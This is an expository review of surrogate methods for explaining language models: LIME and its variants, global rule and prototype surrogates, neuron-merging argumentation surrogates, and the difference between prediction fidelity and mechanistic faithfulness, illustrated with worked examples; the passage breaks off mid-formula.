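# Architecture-mirroring and black-box surrogates for explaining language models

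## What surrogate explanations are and what faithfulness means

A surrogate explanation of a language model is a simpler or more readable model that people study in place of the original, called the target model. Anyone who has the target model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training, can compute every step of its arithmetic exactly, but the arithmetic explains almost nothing to a human reader. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, but these facts fail to convey the principles behind its behaviour.

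A surrogate replaces the full record of the target model's computation with something short enough to follow. But a surrogate can give the same answers as the target and compute them differently, in which case the reader learns about the surrogate and not the target. Some surrogates copy the target's internal layout, and researchers disagree about how much this reduces that risk.

### How a transformer turns tokens into probabilities

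A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The best pet is a", an example from Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), "dog" and "cat" are both likely continuations. Training a model to predict the next token leaves open how it makes its predictions. Beckmann and Queloz describe candidates ranging from text memorised word for word, to counts of short word sequences, to compact general rules, and they argue that a single model can contain all of these. An explanation has to establish which of them the model uses on a given prompt.

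Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it by addition. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update at one token position, leaving out some technical details, as

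hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, aₗ is what that layer's attention adds, and fₗ is what its MLP layer adds. The running total at each position is the residual stream.

An attention head computes its contribution from the residual streams of the current token and all earlier ones, so attention moves information between positions. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the incoming vector, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative values with zero), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

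The model's components pass values to each other only through the residual stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains. A researcher can therefore replace one MLP layer with a different network and leave everything else running. Individual neurons, however, make poor units of explanation, because one neuron often helps represent several concepts.

### Two kinds of surrogate

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe surrogates as interpretable models that copy another model's behaviour and can be built from its inputs and outputs alone. To build such a black-box surrogate, a researcher feeds the target model many inputs, records the outputs, and trains a readable model, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, on the recorded pairs. LIME, a popular method, fits a surrogate to the target's behaviour around a single prediction.

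The reader then interprets the surrogate's own components, such as its branches or weights, which need not correspond to anything inside the target. Geiger and colleagues make this point about LIME, and add that its proponents present this as a benefit because the method works on any model and gives the same explanation for two models that behave identically but differ internally.

An architecture-mirroring surrogate has parts and connections that correspond to those of the target. A prominent example replaces each MLP layer with a transcoder, a wide network that has few units active at a time and is trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input. To build this surrogate, researchers use the target's internal states as well as its outputs.

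The distinction is older than language models. In the 1990s, researchers were trying to turn trained neural networks, which were then small, into if-then rules. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's 1995 *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* classified the methods by five criteria, including translucency, meaning how much of the network's inner structure a method uses. Decompositional methods, which use the most, produce rules for every hidden and output unit, stating which combinations of incoming units are enough to activate it. These methods assume that each unit takes only discrete values after training, such as on and off, as *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) states explicitly.

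Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. In 1994, Craven and Shavlik's *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* recast rule extraction as a learning problem. The learner tries to learn the function the network computes and can query the network with little computation. Their program TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used such queries to grow a decision tree that classified cases as the network did. They judged the tree partly by its fidelity to the network. Mixed methods, called eclectic, inspected the network's internals but reported only rules that led from inputs to outputs.

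This trade-off was already visible thirty years ago. Pedagogical extraction worked on any model but didn't describe its units. Decompositional extraction described the units but relied on the assumption that they behave like switches, which transformer neurons don't.

### Three kinds of agreement

People can't reliably judge whether an explanation is right by how convincing it sounds. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In the paper's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on a reason that played no part in the prediction.

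"Reasoning" is a vague word when applied to a network, and researchers have defined it precisely in many ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different definitions can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. It therefore helps to state which kind of agreement a surrogate has with its target. Three kinds matter here, from loose to strict.

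Agreement on outputs is the loosest form of faithfulness. A surrogate's prediction fidelity is how close its outputs are to the target model's on a stated set of inputs. For LIME, the set is a neighbourhood of inputs around one case, and the measure is the average distance between the two models' outputs. The choice of set matters a good deal, because a surrogate that fits well on ordinary text may fit badly out of distribution, on inputs that differ systematically from those used to train the target or fit the surrogate.

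Agreement under intervention is a stricter standard than agreement on predictions. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal state, made to see what changes downstream. Removing parts of the input one at a time tests attribution fidelity, which is how closely two models agree on how much each part matters. This test is more targeted than comparing predictions, but it does not examine either model's internal states, since a model's response to a shortened prompt is just its output on another prompt.

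Interventions on internal states test whether the surrogate matches the target internally. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the target on a "source" input, records the value of one internal part, and then runs the target on a "base" input with that part set to the recorded value. The researcher makes the same swap in the corresponding part of the surrogate and compares the two models' outputs. Geiger and colleagues define interchange intervention accuracy as the share of swaps on which the outputs match. When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary output accuracy.

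Geiger and colleagues' worked example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the results are "equal" and "unequal", so the answer is False. Replacing the first result with the "unequal" from a source input whose first pair is a square and a triangle changes the answer to True, because both results are now "unequal". They built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, with four neurons for each result, and swapping those neurons' values produced the same change. Three shapes in four places make only 81 inputs, so their code could check every permitted swap. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, so experimenters have to sample. A black-box surrogate doesn't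 allow such swaps, because none of its parts corresponds to a part of the target.

The strictest kind is agreement on internal steps, where the surrogate reaches its output through the same intermediate results as the target, using the same operations in the same order. A surrogate's mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which it does this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that outputs match, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires that the intermediate activations an explanation gives for each layer match the model's own.

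Successful interventions are evidence of shared steps, but not proof. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat alignment between a network and a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for the network to implement the algorithm. Researchers also shouldn't expect a perfect faithfulness score. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simpler than its model must lose some information, and they want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees.

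### Same list, different steps

Sorting shows how much these kinds of agreement can differ, and Olah (2025) uses it in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* to introduce the worry about transcoders. Bubble sort and selection sort are two textbook methods. Bubble sort goes through a list comparing neighbours, swaps any two that are in the wrong order, and repeats until no swaps are needed. Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it into first place, then finds the smallest of the rest and swaps it into second place, and so on.

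Given 3, 1, 4, 2, both return 1, 2, 3, 4. They also agree on every other list of numbers, so prediction fidelity is perfect. Changing the input does not distinguish them either. If we replace the 3 with a 9 before they start, both return 1, 2, 4, 9.

Bubble sort and selection sort return the same output for every input, but their memories differ while they run, so changing a value in memory can distinguish them. After one pass over the original list, bubble sort holds 1, 3, 2, 4 and selection sort holds 1, 3, 4, 2. If the first number in memory is then overwritten with a 9, bubble sort starts its next pass from the beginning, moves the 9 to the end and returns 2, 3, 4, 9. Selection sort doesn't revisit the first position, so it returns 9, 2, 3, 4.

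A third program is a harder case. It holds the same list as bubble sort after every pass, but it computes that list with a formula instead of swapping entries. Each place receives the smaller of the next entry in the old list and the largest old entry up to and including that place, except the last place, which receives the largest entry of all. For example, the formula turns 3, 1, 4, 2 into 1, 3, 2, 4. Geiger and colleagues obtain essentially this rule when they remove the individual comparisons from their causal model of bubble sort. If the memory is overwritten in the same way between passes, the two programs respond identically, so they agree under intervention at the level of whole passes even though they do different things within each pass. Olah remarks that requiring sorting algorithms to have the same memory after every computational step probably forces them to be the same algorithm.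 A surrogate that matches its target once per layer meets a weaker condition, because a layer can contain many steps.

Neural networks can differ in the same way. Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four that sort and two that count, and hard-coded each as a transformer. They generated 100 variants of each, and all 600 models were at least 96% accurate. They then scored how hard it is to tell two groups of models apart by their internal representations, with 1 meaning indistinguishable. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

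Results like these are evidence against the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, because different reasoning can produce the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg found this assumption underlying much of the evaluation literature.

### What would count as evidence

A black-box surrogate with excellent prediction fidelity supports claims only about the target's outputs. An architecture-mirroring surrogate can seem to support claims about the target's internal workings too, because a diagram of its parts looks like a diagram of the target's. The copied layout may be evidence that the surrogate takes the same steps as the target, or it may only help the fitting procedure produce a closer fit.

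Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider what follows when a scientist forces a model to have the same parts and connections as the natural phenomenon it represents. They argue that the constraint guarantees a match only at the level of detail it specifies, and that below this level the model can use any mechanism that fits the data. They add that finding the matching structure in the finished model is not a discovery, because the scientist put it there by assumption. The same argument applies to surrogates, with the target model in place of the phenomenon.

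The target is much easier to experiment on, however. Oh and Jin imagine a network that diagnoses disease from chest X-rays, and ask whether it relies on the disease or on how hospitals position sick patients. If the two always go together, researchers can't find out by collecting more data. They would need an X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, which someone would have to create deliberately. Researchers can routinely create such test cases in a language model because they can set any internal state to any value.

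Some observations are only weak evidence for or against faithfulness. Training optimizes a transcoder to match its layer's output, so a match on text similar to the training text mainly shows that the training worked. Higher prediction fidelity is also weak evidence, because a surrogate with a part for every layer and access to the target's internal states should fit better even if its steps differ from the target's.

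It would be evidence that a model's layout is informative about its computational steps if an architecture-mirroring surrogate passed tests it was not fitted to pass, and did so better than a black-box surrogate of equal prediction fidelity. The surrogate would respond as the target does when researchers change corresponding internal states in both. It would continue to do so out of distribution, where Olah warns that a substitute mechanism may generalise differently. If researchers had planted a known mechanism in the target, the surrogate would recover that mechanism without adding anything of its own.

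If the layout brings only a better fit, its advantage should fade when surrogates are compared at equal prediction fidelity. Surrogates with the same layout and equally good fit could then describe different steps, and a surrogate that closely matched its target on familiar text could stop matching it once someone altered an internal state. The answer may also depend on the level of detail. A surrogate could correctly describe what each layer contributes but misdescribe how the layer computes it, just as the formula program correctly describes every pass of bubble sort but misdescribes the swaps.

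## How black-box surrogates of language models are built

Researchers build a black-box surrogate by sending inputs to the target model and fitting a readable model to its answers. What the surrogate can show about the target depends on which inputs they send and what kind of model they fit. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains single predictions. Global surrogates instead describe the target's decisions across a whole task.

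### LIME step by step

Suppose a model reads a film review and returns the probability that the review is positive. To find out which words produced the score, LIME makes many copies of the review with words missing. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the default procedure. If the review has d different words, LIME draws a random number from 1 to d, picks that many words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. It makes 5,000 copies this way and records each as a row of d ones and zeros, with a one for each word that remains.

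The program sends every copy to the target and stores the score. It then fits the surrogate, a linear model, to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The surrogate's prediction for a copy is a starting value plus one coefficient for each remaining word. The user sees the largest coefficients, which are positive for words that raise the score and negative for words that lower it.

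Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as a search for the surrogate with the lowest total cost:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The target is f, the text is x, and ξ(x) is the explanation of f's output on x. G is the family of readable models the researcher allows, such as weighted sums or shallow decision trees, and g is one of them. "Argmin" means the g that makes the expression in brackets smallest. The local loss L measures how far g's outputs are from f's in the neighbourhood of x defined by the weights πₓ. The complexity penalty Ω(g) grows as g becomes harder to read.

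For weighted sums, the loss is

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where Σ adds up the copies. Each copy has two forms: the text z, which the target reads, and the row of ones and zeros z′, which the surrogate reads. The copy's weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is its distance from the original and the kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The penalty is zero for a surrogate that uses at most K words and infinite for one that uses more. Searching every possible set of K words would take too long, so the program picks K of them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the coefficients of those words alone.

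Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) point out in *bLIMEy* that researchers can swap the parts of this recipe. For example, replacing the weighted sum with a decision tree gives if-then conditions instead of importances. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) describes a version for prompts that uses the Word Mover's Distance as D, which measures how far apart two texts are in meaning.

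LIME can expose a model that relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone can check whether these words change the output by deleting them, and can act on the result without knowing the classifier's internal steps.

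### A worked example: "not good"

LIME's coefficients can be misleading when one word's effect depends on another. Suppose a target model scores the phrase "not good" for positive sentiment. Keeping or removing each word gives only four versions of the phrase, so we can query the model on all of them and weight them equally.

| Words present | Target's score | Linear surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
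| "not" and "good" | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.65 |

With equal weights, the best coefficient for a word is the average score with the word minus the average score without it. This gives 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 for "not" and 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1 for "good". The best starting value is 0.65, and the surrogate then misses every score by 0.15. The squared misses sum to 0.09, and the scores' squared distances from their average sum to 0.35. The surrogate's R², the share of the variation in the target's scores that it reproduces, is therefore 1 − 0.09/0.35, or about 0.74.

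Despite an R² of 0.74, the surrogate is wrong about the effect of "good" in "not good", the phrase it should explain. Its coefficient of +0.1 for "good" implies that deleting the word lowers the score by 0.1, but the deletion raises the score by 0.2, from 0.1 to 0.3. The coefficient is an average of two opposite effects, because "good" adds 0.4 when it stands alone and subtracts 0.2 when "not" is present. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if the target is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that explains it faithfully.

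The surrogate needs a term for the combination of "not" and "good". The formula 0.5 − 0.2·not + 0.4·good − 0.6·(not × good), where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, reproduces all four scores exactly. A long text has far too many possible combinations to try them all. *SPEX* (2025) describes a method that chooses the masks carefully and fits a surrogate with only a few combinations, but it can take tens of thousands of queries.

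*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds surrogates with less computation. It uses the observation that when a combination of words affects a language model's output, smaller combinations within it usually do too. Boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, are good at learning this pattern. ProxySPEX fits such trees to the target's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the strongest combinations. Across four datasets, the resulting surrogates reproduced the target's outputs on new masks about 15% to 25% better than a lasso fit without combinations. They also kept improving with extra queries after the lasso fit had levelled off.

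Even a surrogate that fits perfectly does not show how the model computes its outputs. The four scores in the example could come from a lookup table with four entries or from a negation rule. The rule starts at 0.5 and adds 0.4 for "good", or subtracts 0.4 instead if "not" comes before "good". If "not" has nothing to negate, the rule subtracts 0.2. LIME assigns both programs the same coefficients, and a surrogate with the combination term gives both the same formula.

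This holds for targets of any size. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, with enough copies, LIME's coefficients settle near values that depend only on the target's outputs, the text and the method's settings. A researcher could try to tell the two programs apart with a new phrase such as "not great", but a larger lookup table could contain that phrase too. Changing the value that the negation rule stores for "good" would be a more direct test, but black-box methods don't allow it.

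### From scores to generated text

LIME fits its surrogate to numerical outputs, but a model that summarises or answers questions returns text. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) use functions called scalarizers to turn each output into a number. Their method, MExGen, scores how much each part of a supplied document contributed to the model's answer.

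If the researcher can see the target's probabilities, the scalarizer is the average log probability of the original answer:

S(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

The answer has ℓ tokens, yₜ is the token at position t, and x is the document with some parts missing. The score falls when the missing parts had made the answer likely. If the target returns only text, it writes a new answer from the shortened document, and the scalarizer measures how similar the new answer is to the original. For example, one question asks where Beyoncé was born. Without the sentence that mentions Houston, the target replies that the context does not give her birthplace, and the score is 0.01.

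Thousands of queries per explanation are expensive with a large model, so MExGen begins with large units, such as sentences, and splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. Its variant of LIME, called C-LIME, uses only about 5 or 10 queries per unit. It also removes only a few units at a time, which keeps the copies close to the original. Another way to save money is to query a cheaper model instead of the target, if the two respond alike.

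Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-ranked units until a fifth of the tokens were gone and measuring how far the output moved. They summarised the result as the area under a curve, with a larger area being better. With the same number of queries and the same units, C-LIME clearly beat ordinary LIME at explaining a small summarisation model. On question answering with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, C-LIME scored 56.4, while PartitionSHAP, an existing method that scores spans of text, scored 38.5.

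A simpler procedure, which deletes each unit once and records the change without fitting a surrogate, scored 54.9 on the same task. It stayed within 2.5 points of C-LIME on all eight combinations of model and dataset, so fitting a surrogate added little. The test also resembles the fitting procedure, since both delete parts of the document. A high score is evidence of attribution fidelity, but it does not show how the target combines the parts it relies on.

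The choice of scalarizer also affects the rankings. For a summarising model, rankings based on log probability and those based on BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, had an average correlation of only 0.58. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERTScore version better explained how the model wrote its summary and 35% chose the log-probability version, although only the log-probability version used the model's own probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that the survey measured people's perceptions, not necessarily fidelity.

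### Unstable explanations and unnatural text

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same text can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified this sampling as a source of uncertainty. Sokol and colleagues recommend fixing the random seed so that every run uses the same altered copies of the text. This makes the explanation repeatable, but an unlucky set of copies will produce the same misleading explanation every time.

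More copies also help, but the number required by Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem is impractically large. It grows with the ninth power of the number of different words and contains the factor e^(10/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, that factor alone is about 10⁶⁹. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee at 5,000 copies, though in practice the coefficients may settle with far fewer copies than it requires.

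The kernel width can change the explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau found a text in which the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. The weights can also change the explanation of "not good". Under their formula and the default width, the full phrase has weight 1, each single word 0.50, and the empty phrase 0.0003. If we weight all four versions equally and refit, the coefficient of "not" becomes −0.8 and that of "good" changes from +0.1 to −0.2.

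The new surrogate correctly predicts that deleting "good" from "not good" raises the score by 0.2. But it predicts an impossible probability of 1.1 for the empty phrase, which the target scores at 0.5. Whether "good" appears to raise or lower the score therefore depends on how much of the neighbourhood the researcher fits the linear surrogate to.

Researchers have proposed many fixes for instability. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that choose the copies deterministically, use statistical tests, fit Bayesian surrogates or revise the sampling and weighting. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) warns that the goals can conflict, since explanations that stay closer to the input may take longer to compute.

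Most of these repairs still delete words, which often leaves ungrammatical text. In an example from Mihaila and colleagues, "The movie was bad" can become "movie bad". Such fragments are out of distribution for a model trained on ordinary sentences. The target model still scores them, but it may compute those scores differently than it does for normal text, and the surrogate then averages over both ways of scoring.

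Deleting single tokens corrupts the syntax, so *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to delete whole sentences instead. Another solution is to have a language model write fluent variants of the text. LLiMe, an earlier method, did this with free paraphrases, but a paraphrase can change wording, syntax and tone at once, so a researcher can't tell which change affected the score.

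LIME-LLM restricts the rewriting by having a language model write exactly one new text for each mask, keeping the unmasked words unchanged and filling the gaps. Each explanation uses 20 of these texts. The new words are meant to preserve the target's label in half of them and to push the target towards a different label in the other half.

Mihaila and colleagues compared the explanations with words that human annotators had marked as important, using a score where 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance level. LIME-LLM scored 0.681 on sentiment, 0.627 on toxic language and 0.598 on ungrammatical sentences. Standard LIME scored 0.510, 0.336 and 0.255.

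These are large gains in plausibility but weak evidence of faithfulness. If a classifier relies on a word like "Posting", a faithful explanation should disagree with the annotators. The test also covered only 150 short texts, all of which the target had classified correctly. The targets were BERT classifiers, which are small and do not generate text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no measurable benefit from filling gaps with BERT in MExGen rather than deleting.

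Filling gaps also changes what a coefficient means. If the helper model replaces "good" in "not good" with "bad", the new score reflects the effect of swapping one word for another. The coefficient of "good" then depends partly on which word the helper model inserts.

### Surrogates of a whole model

A global surrogate has to work on texts it has never seen. TREPAN, a program from the 1990s, grew a decision tree to imitate a neural network. It chose the question about the input that best separated the cases by the network's labels, then split each resulting group the same way. When too few cases reached a branch, it generated new ones that met the branch's conditions and had the network label them. Researchers now call training on another model's outputs distillation.

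Decision trees are still used as surrogates. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) describes GELPE, a method that collects the words that local explanations mark as important and fits a tree to them. The paper also offers an alternative, GloVE, whose rules refer to concepts instead of words. It applies both methods to LLM judges, which are language models that evaluate text, here by labelling it harmful or harmless.

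GloVE starts from individual decisions. In one example, a judge wrongly labels as harmful a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. A separate language model proposes concepts for and against that label. LIME picks out the words that influenced the judge, such as "cut off" and "fish", and a language model is then prompted to discard any concept that these words don't support. The resulting short explanation is that the judge labeled the question harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

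The program then merges similar concepts from many such explanations. For each group, a language model suggests several labels, and a fact-checking program chooses the one that follows from the most concepts in the group. After several rounds, GloVE turns the remaining concepts into rules of the form "harmful if A, despite B".

Gajcin and colleagues measured how often each surrogate gave the same label as the judge, Granite Guardian or LlamaGuard, on seven harm-detection datasets.

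| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

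For Granite Guardian, GloVE did better on six of the seven datasets and tied on the other. For LlamaGuard, GELPE, the word-based tree, agreed with the judge more often on five of the seven. But raw agreement can be high for a surrogate that nearly always gives the same label. On BeaverTails with LlamaGuard, both methods agreed with the judge 73% of the time, but GloVE had an F1 score of 0.70 and GELPE 0.16. F1 penalises missed cases and false alarms for one of the labels, and GELPE's score was so low because it missed most of the cases with that label.

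Gajcin and colleagues also altered the texts, and counted GloVE's stable accuracy as a strength. When they pasted unrelated content around the OpenAIMod texts, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by 4. This robustness would be welcome in a replacement for the judge, but it is a defect in an explanation, because rules that stay right where the judge goes wrong no longer describe how the judge behaves.

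The rules also did little to help people understand the judge. Eighteen people saw explanations from one method or the other and predicted the judge's label for ten prompts. Those shown GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those shown GELPE's 58%, which is not a significant difference. Researchers have tested another rule extractor, RuleSHAP, on models with deliberately planted biases, so they know which rules it should find.

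A third kind of global surrogate compares a text with typical examples. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2025) built one for text classification, called ProtoSurE, in *Learning to Explain*. An existing text encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and the surrogate measures how similar that vector is to each of 10 to 100 learned vectors, called prototypes. Each prototype is interpreted using the training sentence closest to it. A weighted sum of the similarities gives a score for each label. Training mainly pushes the surrogate to give the same labels as the target model, while smaller terms in the loss keep every prototype close to some real sentence and discourage prototypes from overlapping.

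In an example hotel review, a sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a "Cleanliness" prototype. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 for the positive label, so the sentence adds 0.87 to the positive score. A sentence about helpful staff adds 0.70. A third sentence, which complains about the pastries and praises the coffee, adds 0.45 because it resembles a "Breakfast" prototype, bringing the total to 2.02. The arithmetic is easy to follow, but even if the surrogate and the target model give the same label, that doesn't show that the target evaluates breakfast as a separate step or treats the mixed sentence as positive.

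ProtoSurE gave the same label as its target model in 89.58% of cases on average, across four language models and four datasets. It is trained on the target's outputs and on scores from inside the target that show which tokens influenced its decision, so it is not a pure black-box surrogate. However, the outputs alone were enough for almost all of this agreement. When Wei and colleagues left the scores out, average agreement for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell only from 91.9% to 91.1%, and the losses for the other three models were just as small.

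*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on the target's internals. It extracts variables from the activations of a fine-tuned classifier, names them with words from the vocabulary and learns compact rules that use them. Across six binary classification tasks, rules with one variable reproduced 76.7% of the classifier's decisions on average, and using 16 variables raised this to 88.8%. A small text model can then predict the variables, so the rules can run without the classifier. Like the eclectic methods of the 1990s, J-Miner uses the target's internals but does not copy its architecture.

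### What a close match can miss

None of these percentages shows which part of the target's behaviour a surrogate has missed. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied cases where the missing part was what made the target worth using. The networks were small regression networks, which predict a number such as a price, and not language models. For each one, Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions and computed a linearity score:

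λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

Here f is the network, g is the best linear surrogate, E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance of the network's predictions. The score is an R² between surrogate and network. A score of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network exactly, and a score near 0 means it does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

On medical insurance cost data, the linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate matched the network closely. But it predicted the true costs less accurately than an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate's R² against the true costs was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the linear model and 0.87 for the network.

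A linear surrogate of the network could not have beaten a linear model fitted directly to the costs on the training data, because the direct fit is the best possible linear model there. The size of the shortfall is more informative. The surrogate missed only 8% of the variation in the network's predictions, but that was enough to lose the network's entire advantage over the simple model, which was just 9 percentage points of R².

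Fidelity was no better as a guide to accuracy on unfamiliar data. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices from the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on the lowest and highest tenths. In the lowest tenth, the linearity score fell to 0.289. In the highest, it stayed near 0.65, so the surrogate was imitating the network about as closely as it had in the middle range. But the network's own predictions had become much less accurate there, and the surrogate now predicted prices better than the network, although it had been clearly worse in the middle range.

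## How surrogates that copy a network's structure are built

Researchers have to look inside a network to explain the steps between its input and its output. In small networks, they display or merge the actual neurons. Single neurons in language models are hard to interpret, so researchers replace whole layers with new networks whose units are easier to interpret.

### Neurons as arguments

*Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) calls methods like LIME "flat" because they link inputs directly to outputs. Its alternative draws on computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a debate as a graph of arguments that support or attack one another.

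The method has three steps. The researcher first chooses which neurons, or groups of neurons, to show and draws an arrow between two of them wherever the network has a path. Next, the researcher labels each arrow to turn the drawing into an argument graph. In the simplest version, an arrow counts as support if the first neuron's activation multiplied by the connection's weight is positive, and as attack if the product is negative. For example, a neuron with activation 0.5 and a connection of weight −2 attacks the neuron it feeds. Finally, the researcher selects the strongest arguments and presents them in a readable form, such as a dialogue or word clouds.

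Albini and colleagues applied this to a small network that sorts news articles by topic. It takes 150 words as input and has 20 filters, which are units that respond to short runs of words. The graph has one level each for words, filters and the predicted topic. For one article it contained 73 arguments, too many to take in at once, so the display kept only the top three supporters and attackers. It showed each filter as a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most in a sample of training texts.

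The middle level can hold information that a flat explanation misses. Albini and colleagues made small changes to inputs, for example by translating a text into another language and back, and kept the pairs where the predicted probability changed by less than 5%. Across three networks, the intermediate activations in these pairs still differed by 19.2% to 41.3% on average. When they kept only pairs with similar activations, the differences between the explanations shrank by 32.2% to 55.8%. A faithful explanation should behave this way, but the result is weak evidence of faithfulness because the method calculates the strength of each argument from the network's own internal values.

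An argument graph of this kind is a partial diagram of the network's run on one input. It can't process a new input by itself, so it makes no predictions to compare with the network's.

### Merging similar neurons

Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni's *SpArX* (2023) describes a method that produces a working surrogate for multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made entirely of layers of neurons, with no attention. Potyka had shown in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Gradual Argumentation Frameworks* (2020) how to read such a network as an argument graph, with every neuron as an argument and every connection as support or attack. That graph is as large as the network, so it is no easier to understand. SpArX therefore shrinks the network before translating it.

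One method runs the network on a dataset, groups the neurons in each hidden layer that have similar activations, and replaces each group with one neuron. The new neuron's bias and incoming weights are the averages of the group's. Its outgoing weights are the sums of the group's, because it must supply the input that the whole group gave to the next layer. The surrogate keeps the number and order of the layers.

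Merging neurons can preserve a network's output while losing the original neurons' activations. Suppose a network has one input and two hidden neurons without biases. The neurons multiply the input by 2 and by 4, replace negative results with zero, and pass their values to the output with a weight of 1. For an input of 1, their activations are 2 and 4, and the output is 6. The merged neuron has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, so its activation is 3 and the output is still 6. The two networks give the same output for every input, but for positive inputs the merged neuron's activation differs from those of both original neurons.

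Researchers therefore need separate measures for outputs and internal activations. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, use two measures from the SpArX work. Input-output unfaithfulness is

G(μ) = Σₓ Σᵥ (Oₓ(v) − Oₓᵘ(v))²

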